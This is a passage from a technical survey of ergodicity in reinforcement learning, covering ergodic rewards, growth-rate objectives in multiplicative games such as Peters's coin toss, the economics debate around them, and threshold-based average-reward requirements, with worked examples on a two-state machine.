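The definitions so far concern states, but Baumann and colleagues define ergodicity for rewards by comparing two averages. The ensemble average at step *t* is the mean reward at that step across many independent runs, and it approaches the expected reward E[*R*ₜ] as the number of runs grows. The time average is the limit of the running average of rewards in a single run.

Rewards are strongly ergodic if, for every step *t* and with probability 1,

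E[*R*ₜ] = lim (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₘ)/*m* as *m* → ∞.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on *t*, so the expected reward must be the same at every step, including the first. The left-hand side isn't random, so almost every run must have the same time average. If the machine starts working on the fast setting, its rewards are not strongly ergodic, because the expected reward is 1 at the first step and 0.9 at the second, while the time average is 0.8.

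Rewards are asymptotically ergodic if E[*R*ₜ] approaches the time average as *t* grows. This allows the process time to settle down. Strong ergodicity implies asymptotic ergodicity, because an expected reward that equals the time average at every step also equals it in the limit.

Baumann and colleagues prove one theorem for each definition. Both theorems assume finitely many states and actions, fixed transition probabilities, and a reward that depends only on the action and the transition.

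The first theorem is that rewards are strongly ergodic if the chain is ergodic and its first state comes from the stationary distribution. The proof has one part for the expected reward and one for the time average. A chain that starts in its stationary distribution stays in it. On the fast setting, a machine that works with probability 0.8 at the start works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 at the next step, and the same is true at every later step, so the expected reward is always 0.8. The second part uses the strong law of large numbers for Markov chains. In an irreducible finite chain, the fraction of time spent in each state converges to its stationary probability with probability 1, so the average reward over a run also converges to 0.8. Neither part requires aperiodicity, so the theorem is also true for periodic chains.

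Under the second theorem, rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any starting state if the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, with or without transient states. The state probabilities then approach the stationary distribution geometrically. On the fast setting, the expected rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on from a working start, and 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and so on from a broken one. In both cases the distance from 0.8 halves at every step. The time average is still 0.8, because transient states don't affect it.

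*One Probability, Two Roles* gives a related result for chains that may have infinitely many states. The average reward converges if the chain is aperiodic and "positive Harris recurrent", which means roughly that the chain has a stationary distribution and, from any start, keeps returning to every region that has positive probability under that distribution.

The conditions of the second theorem are easy to check for one known policy from a diagram of the possible transitions. Checking them for every policy is much harder, because an MDP with 20 states and two actions in each has over a million deterministic policies. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) notes that deciding whether an MDP is unichain is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all MDPs. The paper gives fast algorithms for MDPs with a state that is recurrent under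 every deterministic policy or absorbing under some action. The machine's working state has both properties. The communicating condition takes only polynomial time to check on any finite MDP, according to Ortner.

Baumann and colleagues argue that an agent seldom needs every policy to have a single recurrent class. It is usually enough for the best policy to have a single recurrent class that the agent can reach from every state. Bad policies may then have several recurrent classes, as long as the agent can leave those classes by changing its policy.

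The table applies each definition to the two-state machine without the scrapyard.

| Sense of "ergodic" | Condition | Does the machine meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ergodic chain | Irreducible and aperiodic | On fast, yes. On slow, no |
| MDP ergodic under every policy | Every stationary deterministic policy gives an irreducible chain | No |
| MDP ergodic under some policy | Some policy visits every state infinitely often | Yes |
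| Strongly ergodic rewards | Expected reward at every step equals the time average | On fast, only from the stationary distribution. On slow, only if it starts out working |
| Asymptotically ergodic rewards | Expected reward approaches the time average | Yes, on both settings |

An MDP that is ergodic under every policy is also ergodic under some policy, and it is unichain. The machine shows that the converse is false. If a chain is ergodic, its rewards are asymptotically ergodic wherever it starts, but the slow setting shows that rewards can be asymptotically ergodic even when the chain is not ergodic.

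Hutter's condition implies little about the rewards of any particular policy. In the ring of three states from the first section, some policy visits every state forever, so the MDP meets his condition. But suppose the states have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first state is random and the agent always stays put. Each run then repeats its first reward forever, so only the runs that start in the state with reward 0.5 average the expected reward of 0.5.

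### Three test cases

Ortner, following an example in Martin Puterman's textbook, describes a chain that switches between two states at every step, with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The time average of the rewards is 1/2 whichever state comes first. From a known start, however, the expected reward at each step is either 1 or 0 and never approaches 1/2, so the rewards are not ergodic in either of Baumann and colleagues' senses. If a fair coin picks the first state, the expected reward is 1/2 at every step, and the same chain has strongly ergodic rewards.

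The gain does not have this problem, because it averages the expected rewards over all steps and so equals 1/2 from either start. The effect of the start appears only in the bias, which is 1/4 from the state with reward 1 and −1/4 from the other, so the better start is worth half a unit of total reward.

Baumann and colleagues consider aperiodicity a mild requirement, since a single action that sometimes leaves the state unchanged is usually enough to break the cycle. Suppose the chain above stays in the state with reward 0 for another step with probability 0.01. It is now aperiodic, so its rewards are asymptotically ergodic, with a time average of about 0.4975. However, the expected reward still oscillates, and it takes about 390 steps to stay within 0.01 of this limit.

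The second case, from *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023), is an MDP that stays in its initial state forever and gives a reward of 1 in every state. If it has more than one state, the chain is not ergodic by any of the definitions above, because its state always depends on where it started. But both averages are 1, so the rewards are strongly ergodic.

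The same paper claims to give an example of the reverse, an ergodic chain whose rewards are not ergodic, but the rewards in its example are ergodic, as the theorems in the 2026 paper imply. The chain has two states, with rewards of +1 and −1, and it switches between them with probability 1/2 at each step. Baumann and colleagues argue that the total reward is a random walk with unbounded variance, so the time average does not equal the expected reward of 0. That variance does grow without bound, but it is only about *T* after *T* steps, so the variance of the average is about 1/*T*, which goes to 0. After 10,000 steps, the total is typically around 100 away from zero, so the average is around 0.01 away.

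In the third case, a fair coin flip decides whether the chain starts in a state with reward +1 or a state with reward −1, and it stays there forever. The expected reward is 0 at every step, but each run averages either +1 or −1. The process is stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time, so stationarity alone does not make rewards ergodic. If the chain is known to start in the state with reward +1, the expected reward is 1, which matches the average of every run. Whether rewards are ergodic therefore depends partly on how the starting state is chosen.

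A single run cannot reveal this failure, because an observer who sees a reward of +1 for a million steps cannot tell this process from one that always gives +1. Detecting the difference requires several runs with independent starts, or knowledge of how the environment works. Baumann and colleagues list a principled empirical measure of non-ergodicity as an open problem.

The three cases also suggest a weaker condition that is enough for one run to give the long-run average over all runs. A run's average depends only on the recurrent class it ends up in, so almost every run's average equals the gain if and only if all the recurrent classes the agent might reach from its start have the same gain. The alternating chain and the chain that always gives 1 meet this condition, but the chain with +1 and −1 does not.

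A single run's long-run average reward can equal the average over all runs even if the policy has several recurrent classes. For example, if a stationary policy attains the best gain from every state of a weakly communicating MDP, each of its recurrent classes must have that gain, and so must almost every run.

### How ergodicity fails

Baumann and colleagues discuss several features of an environment that can break ergodicity, including an **absorbing state**, such as a delivery robot being wrecked beyond repair. A chain with such a state and at least one other is not irreducible, so the first theorem doesn't apply, but the second still can. With the scrapyard, "always fast" ends up in the scrapped state with probability 1, so its chain is aperiodic and has only one recurrent class. From a working start, the expected reward is about 0.15 after 100 steps and below 0.005 after 300, and the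 time average is 0. The rewards are therefore asymptotically ergodic, even though the machine is certain to be scrapped.

An absorbing state breaks asymptotic ergodicity if a run may or may not end there and its long-run average depends on whether it does. The machine that starts out broken and then runs slow is an example: its gain is 0.48, but no run has that average. Assuming ergodicity rules out this uncertainty about a run's average, but still allows environments where every run ends in disaster.

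**Disconnected parts** can also break ergodicity, because a run never leaves the part in which it starts. Baumann and colleagues imagine that the delivery robot may work in a small town or a big city, with different risks in each. Averaging over both may favour a policy that is best in neither. Suppose, for example, that an owner is equally likely to receive either of two makes of machine, with three settings that have the following gains:

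| Setting | First make | Second make | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.625 |
| Slow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The medium setting has the highest expected gain, but fast is better on the first make and slow is better on the second. An owner who finds out which make has arrived can choose the right setting and gain 0.7 on average.

The theorems also assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed, so **changing dynamics** can break ergodicity. Baumann and colleagues mention agents that must keep adapting to new conditions, and groups of agents that learn at the same time. Each agent in such a group faces a changing environment because the others keep updating their policies. An environment with fixed rules may also seem to change if it is too complex for the agent to model.

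The running average can still converge when the chance of a breakdown changes over time. Suppose damp weather makes breakdowns more likely, and the weather switches between damp and dry at random with fixed probabilities. If we include the weather in the state, the machine has four states and fixed transition probabilities again, so the theorems apply. The running average also converges if the chance of a breakdown settles towards a fixed value. For example, if the chance on the fast setting rises from 0.1 towards 0.4 as the machine ages, the expected reward and the running average both approach 0.5. But if the chance keeps switching between 0.1 and 0.4, in periods that double in length, neither of them converges.

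The remaining source of failure is **a reward that depends on accumulated reward**, as in a coin-toss game where each win or loss is a percentage of the player's current wealth. Rewards that depend on earlier rewards can still be ergodic if the influence of those earlier rewards fades, so Baumann and colleagues are too broad in saying that such rewards are generally non-ergodic. Suppose each reward is half the previous one plus either 0 or 1/2, depending on a fair coin. The influence of the first reward then halves at every step, and the expected reward and the time average both approach 1/2.

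In the coin-toss game, the influence of earlier rewards doesn't fade, because every win or loss affects the size of all later ones. Including the player's wealth in the state makes the process Markov again, but Baumann and colleagues point out that wealth has no stationary distribution, since its variance grows without bound. They compare a controller that keeps the water in a tank near a set level with a robot that should travel as far as possible. The water level can settle into a stationary distribution, but the distance travelled can't.

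The distance the robot covers in each step may still be ergodic, just as the rewards of +1 and −1 were ergodic although their total was not. Averaging the change per step can therefore be enough for a quantity that grows by addition. This does not work for the player's wealth, because the size of each change depends on how much the player already has.

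## Rewards that multiply and the growth rate of a single run

The coin-toss game comes from the work of the physicist Ole Peters, and Baumann and colleagues use it to test learning agents. A player starts with 100 and tosses a fair coin each round. The player's wealth rises by 50% on heads and falls by 40% on tails. The reward is the change in wealth, so wealth equals the initial 100 plus the sum of the rewards so far.

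The two factors average (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail, in either order, multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A long run contains nearly equal numbers of heads and tails, so its wealth is multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

| Rounds | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
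| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.00014 |

A few very lucky runs account for the gap between the expectation and the median. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which are about one in 62,000 runs. Baumann and colleagues simulated ten players for 1,000 rounds, and all ten ended up with almost nothing.

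### The growth rate and the best stake

If *W*(*T*) is the player's wealth after *T* rounds, the time-average growth rate is

*g* = lim ln(*W*(*T*)/*W*(0))/*T* as *T* → ∞.

The logarithm turns a product of factors into a sum. Each round adds either ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 to the logarithm of wealth, and the rounds are independent, so by the strong law of large numbers *g* equals (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2 ≈ −0.053 with probability 1. The changes in the logarithm of wealth are ergodic, although the changes in wealth itself are not. For a quantity that grows by addition, the corresponding rate is the limit of (*W*(*T*) − *W*(0))/*T*, which is the long-run average reward.

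Now let the player stake only a fraction *F* of current wealth in each round and keep the rest. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.5*F* and tails by 1 − 0.4*F*, so

*g*(*F*) = ½ ln[(1 + 0.5*F*)(1 − 0.4*F*)] = ½ ln(1 + 0.1*F* − 0.2*F*²).

The expression in the last bracket is largest where its derivative, 0.1 − 0.4*F*, is zero, which is at *F* = 0.25. At that stake the growth factor is √1.0125, a growth rate of about 0.6% a round. Baumann and colleagues identify this as the stake given by the Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956.

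| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Growth of a single run per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3.75% | −1.9% |
| 1 | 5% | −5.1% |

Expected wealth is highest with the largest possible stake. In a single run, however, any stake above one half makes wealth approach zero without ever reaching it.

### The argument for the growth rate

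The case for using *g* as the measure is that the agent has only one run, and in almost every run wealth eventually follows the growth rate. A policy with a higher growth rate than another therefore eventually gets ahead in almost every run and stays ahead, by a factor that increases without limit. So an agent that cares about its own run should prefer the policy with the higher growth rate, regardless of expected wealth.

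An agent depends less on a single run if it can pool its money with others who face separate risks. Suppose three players toss separate coins, and after every round they pool their money and divide it equally. The pool's growth factor is then 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 or 0.6, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, which gives a growth rate of about +1.6% a round even if everyone stakes everything. With more players, the rate approaches the growth rate of the expected value. Pooling would not help if one coin decided the result for all of them. Robson, Samuelson and Steiner (2023), in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, show more generally that ordinary utility maximisation is equivalent to maximising growth when individuals face separate risks, while growth-optimal investment is equivalent to maximising growth when they all face the same risk.

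The claim about almost every run is a theorem, at least when rounds are independent and the stake is constant. Using it to decide what the agent should prefer adds a value judgement that runs whose probability shrinks to zero should get no weight, however large their rewards.

Peters (2019), in *The ergodicity problem in economics*, presents the issue as a conceptual mistake in economics and argues that attention to ergodicity resolves many of the field's puzzles "in a natural and empirically testable way". He notes that Pascal and Fermat, whose letters established the expected value, wanted to settle a question of fairness rather than find gambling advice.

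### Objections and replies

Economists have rejected Peters's claim that expected utility theory, their standard account of choice under risk, assumes ergodicity. The theory assigns a utility to each possible outcome and ranks gambles by the expected value of that utility. In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that it makes no assumption about processes over time, since it also applies to a single decision by a single person. Peters had also objected that he does not harvest the average consequences of the actions of his "multiverse clones". Doctor and colleagues answer that people imagine outcomes that may never happen whenever they decide under uncertainty. They are right on this point, because the expectation can be used to rank gambles even if no run ever matches it.

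**Maximising the growth rate may be the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility.** If an agent stakes a constant fraction *F* of its wealth, the expected logarithm of wealth after *T* rounds is ln *W*(0) + *Tg*(*F*). An agent with logarithmic utility therefore stakes a quarter of its wealth whether it plays one round or a thousand. In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics, the research programme of Peters and others, as "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification".

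Supporters reply that the logarithm follows from the rules of the game, not from the player's preferences. If heads added 50 and tails subtracted 40 whatever the player's wealth, a long run would gain 5 per round on average, and a player who could borrow to get through losing streaks would have no reason to use a logarithm. They conclude that the same person should take more risk when gains add than when they multiply.

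Meder and colleagues tested this prediction on people, and Doctor and colleagues describe the design of a preliminary version. Participants began each half of the experiment with about $150 and made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles. The gambles added or subtracted money in one half and multiplied wealth in the other, and ten randomly chosen rounds determined the payout. Participants were more cautious in the multiplicative half. Doctor and colleagues offer the alternative explanation that people find compounding harder to judge and avoid what they cannot judge. Evidence about how people choose does not establish what the designer of an artificial agent should maximise.

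The exchange in *Econ Journal Watch* did not settle the matter either. Ford and Kay argue that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, and that no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) reply that Ford and Kay wrongly take the theory to apply only where no measurable uncertainty remains. The coin toss supports the reply here, because a player who knows the growth rate exactly is still very uncertain about their wealth. After 1,000 rounds at a quarter stake, one standard deviation in the logarithm of wealth corresponds to a factor of about 34. Hulme and colleagues also read the critique as claiming that the two theories are equivalent. Ford and Kay (2024) answer that this misinterprets their paper and that their criticism still stands.

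The growth rate and logarithmic utility differ in how much a single loss affects an agent's score. Losing half of one's wealth before the first round reduces logarithmic utility by ln 2, but lowers the growth rate over *T* rounds by only (ln 2)/*T*, which goes to zero as *T* grows. A single loss short of total ruin therefore does not affect the long-run growth rate, much as a finite stretch of rewards does not affect the long-run average reward.

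**An agent may prefer a small chance of a huge gain.** Suppose a player needs 10,000 within 100 rounds and has no use for less. Staking everything each round gives a 1.8% chance of success, while staking a quarter each round gives about 0.02%. The quarter stake has the higher growth rate but is clearly worse for this purpose. Peters, quoted by Doctor and colleagues, attributes differences in behaviour to circumstances, such as this player's deadline: "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are". This reply doesn't address a player who has no deadline and values each additional unit of money equally. That player can stake everything without inconsistency, knowing that ruin is almost certain. Doctor and colleagues add that most people don't try to maximise the wealth they have at the end of their lives, because they also need money to spend along the way.

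**Real agents have finite horizons.** A limit over infinitely many rounds implies nothing by itself about any fixed number of rounds. Doctor and colleagues give an example that starts with $10,000 and lasts three rounds. Process A multiplies wealth by 10⁻³ each round, which leaves less than half a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ otherwise, so it leaves $10 million with a probability above 0.999. In powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round and B's is about −19. A therefore has the higher growth rate, although virtually everyone would choose B.

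Logarithmic utility also favours A, so the example counts equally against that criterion. The growth rate gives the right order for an extremely long game because B's disaster happens about once in 10,000 rounds, but B is still more likely than not to be ahead after 6,900 rounds. *In this particular battle between physicists and economists* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that economists already treat a single bet differently from a series of 50 or 100.

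How many rounds count as "long" depends on the game. If two players bet on the same tosses, the one who stakes a quarter has more than the one who stakes everything unless heads come up more than 58.5% of the time. The quarter-staker is ahead with probability 62% after 10 rounds and 96% after 100, so the long-run result soon becomes very likely. It takes longer for playing to reliably beat not playing. A player who stakes a quarter has a 69% chance of having more than the initial 100 after 100 rounds and about a 96% chance after 1,000, because a growth rate of 0.6% per round is small compared with the fluctuations.

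### Does average-reward learning solve the problem?

Baumann and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that maximising long-run average reward does not avoid the problem with expectations, even though it takes infinitely many steps into account. The gain averages expected rewards, so, they argue, an agent that maximises it will still stake everything in the coin toss.

Their conclusion is right for this game, although the gain does not identify the full stake as best. Expected wealth after *T* rounds is 100(1 + 0.05*F*)ᵀ, and dividing this by *T* gives a quantity that goes to infinity for every positive stake. The gain is therefore infinite for stakes of both 0.01 and 1, so it cannot be used to rank them.

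Dropping the expectation is not enough to fix this. In a single run, the average change in wealth per round goes to infinity for every stake between 0 and one half and to zero for every stake above one half, so it separates growth from ruin but does not show that a quarter is the best stake.

The failure depends on rewards that grow without bound. In a finite MDP, total reward can grow at most in proportion to time, and the gain describes almost every run of a policy with a single recurrent class. Baumann and colleagues begin their 2026 paper with a delivery robot that can take a risky 10-step route, with a 1% chance of destruction per trip, or a safe 20-step route. The risky route earns about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. Comparing gains leads to the correct choice, because the gain is 80/20 = 4 points per step for the safe route and 0 for the risky one, where the robot is eventually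 destroyed.

Average-reward learning can also handle the coin toss if the designer defines the reward as the change in the logarithm of wealth rather than the change in wealth. That reward takes only two values for a given stake, and its long-run average is exactly *g*(*F*), so the gain is highest at a stake of a quarter. The remaining difficulty is finding the right transformation when the agent does not know how its rewards grow.

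### Learning a transformation from data

In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues start with a player who can choose any stake between 0 and 1. They train the player for 100,000 episodes using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm, with its standard settings, then run the resulting policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. They repeat the training and the runs with the change in the logarithm of wealth as the reward, and then with a transformation that the algorithm estimates from data.

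To estimate the transformation, they record one run at full stake and fit a smooth curve to the size of the squared changes in wealth at each level of wealth *u*. If *v*(*u*) is the fitted curve, the transformation is

*h*(*x*) = ∫ d*u*/√*v*(*u*), with the integral taken up to *x*.

Dividing by √*v*(*u*) makes the typical change about the same size at every level of wealth. In the coin toss, the mean squared change is (0.25 + 0.16)*u*²/2 = 0.205*u*². The integrand is then proportional to 1/*u*, so *h* is a multiple of the logarithm. The method should therefore recover the correct transformation, apart from errors in the fitted curve.

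| Policy | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds | Mean wealth |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward is the change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| PPO, reward is the change in the logarithm | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| PPO, reward uses the learned transformation | 17,517 | 956,884 |
| Constant quarter stake, calculated exactly | 49,800 | 24.8 million |

Training with the transformed rewards produces a winning policy instead of a losing one, though neither agent trained this way reaches the median of the best constant stake. Baumann and colleagues note that results vary between training runs and that these agents sometimes settle on never betting.

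The untransformed agent's low mean is surprising, since this agent should be maximising the mean. Baumann and colleagues explain that its training included rare, very large wins, which a test of 100 runs will usually miss. When they repeated the test with a million runs, the mean rose to about 48,010. They take this to show that the agent has a higher mean than the one trained on logarithms, but they compare its mean over a million runs with the other agent's mean over 100. With payoffs this uneven, either sample mean may be far below the true expectation.

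They also tried an exponential transformation from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, a field that looks for policies with less variable results. The transformation's risk-averse version never bet, and its risk-seeking version produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. These results fit the theory, because an exponential suits returns that grow logarithmically, and wealth in the coin toss grows or shrinks exponentially.

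For tasks other than the coin toss, they combined the learned transformation with REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates its policy after each complete episode, and averaged the results over five runs. In the cart-pole task, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they trained on episodes of 100 steps and tested on 200 steps with a pole twice as long. The transformed version did slightly better than the standard one. In the reacher task, where a jointed arm has to reach a target, they lengthened one of the arm's links from 1 to 1.5 for the test. Only the transformed version coped with the change, while the standard one scored close to the minimum. These experiments support the claim that the transformation makes policies more robust, but they are weaker evidence about growth rates because rewards in these tasks don't compound.

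The method needs a recorded run of returns before it can compute the transformation, so it does not fit algorithms that update after every step. The transformation also depends only on accumulated reward, but in more complex environments it may also need to depend on the state and action.

### Adding a geometric mean to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, avoid learning a transformation. Their objective is a weighted average,

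(1 − λ) × expected discounted reward + λ × time-average growth rate,

where λ is between 0 and 1. For multiplicative growth, the geometric mean of the growth factors gives the growth rate. They prove a version of this for accumulated reward that follows geometric Brownian motion, a continuous-time model of random percentage changes. If state *i* has average growth μᵢ and volatility σᵢ, and the agent spends a fraction *d*ᵢ of its time there, the growth rate is the sum of *d*ᵢ(μᵢ − σᵢ²/2). The subtracted term is the cost of volatility to a single run.

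In most tasks, rewards can be negative, so a geometric mean may not exist. The practical algorithm therefore adds up the rewards in a window of *N* steps, takes the *N*th root of the sum's absolute value and restores the sign. With *N* = 2, a sum of 100 becomes 10 and a sum of −100 becomes −10. The result is only a rough substitute for a growth rate, because it changes if rewards are measured in cents instead of dollars, whereas a true growth rate doesn't depend on the unit. The root also shrinks large losses, not just large gains, so it does not consistently penalise risk.

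Sheng and Baumann compare the algorithm with ordinary multi-step Q-learning, which is the case λ = 0, testing each policy on 100 episodes. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, every non-zero λ they tried with *N* = 2 beat the baseline. In cart-pole, most of the values they tried with *N* = 5 did. Median and mean scores rose in both tasks. Sheng and Baumann call the cart-pole rewards relatively ergodic, so the improvement there can hardly come from correcting a large gap between time and ensemble averages. The coin toss is a more direct test, and Baumann and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that the algorithm learns a winning policy there with λ = 1. The algorithm so far handles only discrete actions, and the user has to tune both λ and *N*.

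### Repeating the decision during training

*Model-agnostic solutions for deep reinforcement learning in non-ergodic contexts* (Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis, 2026) leaves the reward unchanged and holds the agent to its choice for several rounds of each training episode. In the simpler of its experiments, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2, while a risky action halves wealth with probability *p* and doubles it otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected value up to *p* ≈ 0.53, but the higher growth rate only up to *p* ≈ 0.37. The value of *p* at which a trained agent switches to the safe action therefore indicates whether its choices track expected value or growth rate.

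The experiment used 40 agents for each setting, trained over 10,000 episodes with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. Agents that made one decision per episode switched near the expected-value point. With more decisions per episode, the switch moved towards the growth-rate point, and a few repetitions were enough for most of the shift.

In the other experiment, the agent chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest. The investment triples with probability *p* and otherwise falls to a fifth of its value. Investing everything maximises expected wealth when *p* exceeds 2/7, while investing a fraction of 1.75*p* − 0.5, up to a maximum of 1, maximises the growth rate. At *p* = 1/2, the two fractions are 100% and 37.5%. Verbruggen and colleagues trained 20 agents for 100,000 episodes with an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses the fraction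 and another estimates its value. The agents chose a fraction at the start of each episode and kept it for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 rounds. With one round they came close to the all-or-nothing rule, and with more rounds they came close to the growth-optimal fraction. A single agent could also learn the rule for all values of *p*, but its training took longer and was less stable.

The reward in this experiment is still final wealth minus initial wealth. At *p* = 1/2, an agent that maximised its expected value exactly would invest everything, whether the episode had one round or twenty, so the shift must come from the training process, not the objective. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that typical outcomes dominate what an agent experiences over repeated rounds. Their loss function, which limits the influence of extreme errors on the value estimates, may also contribute. If so, a learner that estimated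 expected wealth more accurately could return to investing everything.

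## Staying above a threshold from some time on

Growth rates and long-run averages let good periods make up for bad ones, which some users cannot accept. In *Stability in Graphs and Games*, Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues (2016) give the example of a food production system that must deliver a certain amount every day as well as enough on average. A steady reward of 1 has the same long-run average as a reward of *n* on one step in every *n* and 0 on the rest, but only the steady reward meets the daily requirement.

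A user with this need can choose a threshold *c* and ask whether the agent's reward stays at or above *c* from some time on.

### Four versions of the requirement

The table lists four ways to make this exact, from the strongest to the weakest.

| Name | What a run must do |
|---|---|
| Every reward | After some time, every single reward is at least *c* |
| Every window | After some time, every average over *W* consecutive steps is at least *c*, for a fixed *W* |
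| Lower average | The lower limit of the running average is at least *c* |
| Upper average | The upper limit of the running average is at least *c* |

Each requirement implies the ones below it. If every reward is at least *c*, so is every average of rewards. If every window average is at least *c* from some time on, we can divide the rest of the run into consecutive windows. The running average can then fall below *c* only because of the steps before that time and the unfinished window at the end, and the effect of both shrinks to zero as the run gets longer. The last implication holds because the lower limit never exceeds the upper limit.

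The converses are false. Rewards that alternate between 1 and 0.2 average 0.6 over any two consecutive steps, so with *c* = 0.5 and *W* = 2 they meet the every-window requirement but not the every-reward one. The machine on the fast setting meets the lower-average requirement but not the every-window one, as a calculation below shows. For the earlier sequence of ones and zeros in blocks that grow tenfold, the running average has a lower limit of 1/11 and an upper limit of 10/11, so the sequence meets only the upper-average requirement.

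A run that passes with *W* = 2 also passes with *W* = 4, because each four-step average is the mean of two two-step averages. But it may fail with *W* = 3. For example, rewards that alternate between 0 and 1 average 1/2 over any two steps, but only 1/3 over the three steps 0, 1, 0.

The lower-average requirement also allows the running average to dip below *c* infinitely often, as long as the dips shrink to zero. For example, the machine's running average on the fast setting keeps crossing 0.8, but it meets the requirement at *c* = 0.8 because it converges to that value.

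A requirement is prefix-independent if adding or removing finitely many steps at the start of a run never changes whether the run meets it (Gaba, 2026, *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes*). All four requirements have this property.

A run either meets a requirement or fails it. A policy may produce many different runs, so its score is the probability that a run it produces meets the requirement.

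### The machine with a threshold of 0.5

On the slow setting, a working machine earns 0.6 at every step. A broken machine returns to work with probability 1 and then earns 0.6 forever, so the slow setting scores 1 on all four requirements.

The fast setting has a long-run average of 0.8, so it scores 1 on the lower and upper averages. It scores 0 on the every-reward requirement, because the machine keeps breaking down and earns nothing while it is broken.

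With a window of *W* = 10 steps, the average reward on the fast setting is below 0.5 exactly when the machine is broken on at least six of those steps, because it earns 1 when working and 0 when broken. A broken machine stays broken for each further step with probability 0.6, so a breakdown lasts at least six steps with probability 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078. Working periods last 10 steps on average and repairs last 2.5, so a new breakdown begins about every 12.5 steps. A breakdown of six or more steps therefore begins about every 161 steps.

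The lengths of the breakdowns are independent of each other. An infinite series of independent trials with the same positive chance of success has infinitely many successes with probability 1, by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma. So, with probability 1, infinitely many windows have an average below 0.5.

A longer window only makes the failures rarer. With *W* = 100, a single breakdown of 51 steps is enough to cause one. A breakdown lasts at least that long with probability 0.6⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹², so such breakdowns are about 1.5 trillion steps apart on average, but an endless run still contains infinitely many. Shorter breakdowns close together cause failures much more often. The fast setting scores 0 for every *W*.

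| Requirement, with *c* = 0.5 | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Every reward | 1 | 0 |
| Every window, for any *W* | 1 | 0 |
| Lower average | 1 | 1 |
| Upper average | 1 | 1 |

The gain ranks fast above slow. The every-reward and every-window requirements reverse that order, and the two average requirements leave the settings tied.

### Finding the best probability

Most of the algorithms come from formal verification, the part of computer science that checks whether systems meet exact specifications. Verification researchers call an "eventually always" requirement a co-Büchi objective. A run meets one if, from some time on, it visits only states from an allowed set. *Probabilistic Systems with LimSup and LimInf Objectives* (Chatterjee and Henzinger, 2008) uses such objectives to handle the lower limit of the rewards themselves. In a finite MDP, this limit is the highest reward level that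 a run stays at or above from some time on.

Their method relies on end components. An end component is a set of states, together with some of the actions available there, such that none of these actions can lead outside the set and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. It is maximal if no larger end component contains it. Unlike a recurrent class, which is defined for one fixed policy, an end component describes where the agent could stay by choosing suitable actions.

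Under any policy, including one that learns, the states and actions that a run uses infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. To meet the every-reward requirement, a run must therefore settle in an end component whose actions all have rewards of at least *c*. The best score is the highest probability of reaching such a component.

For the machine with the scrapyard, where the slow setting is harmless, and *c* = 0.5, we first delete every action with a reward below 0.5. This removes waiting for repair and the only action in the scrapped state. Then we look for the maximal end components in what is left. The fast setting can't belong to one, because it may lead to the broken state, where no action remains. The only end component is the working state with the slow setting.

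Finally, we restore the deleted actions and maximise the probability of reaching that component. This probability is 1 from the working state, 0 from the scrapped state and, as before, 0.8 from the broken state. A broken machine's score is therefore the probability that its owner ends up with a steady income. In larger MDPs, we can compute these probabilities by linear programming, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

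Chatterjee and Henzinger's algorithm covers all thresholds at once. It starts at the highest reward level and finds the states from which the agent can, with probability 1, eventually keep its reward there. It labels these states with that level, removes them along with any states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding them, and repeats the search one level down. A linear program then finds a policy that maximises the expected lower limit of rewards, and this policy can be stationary and deterministic.

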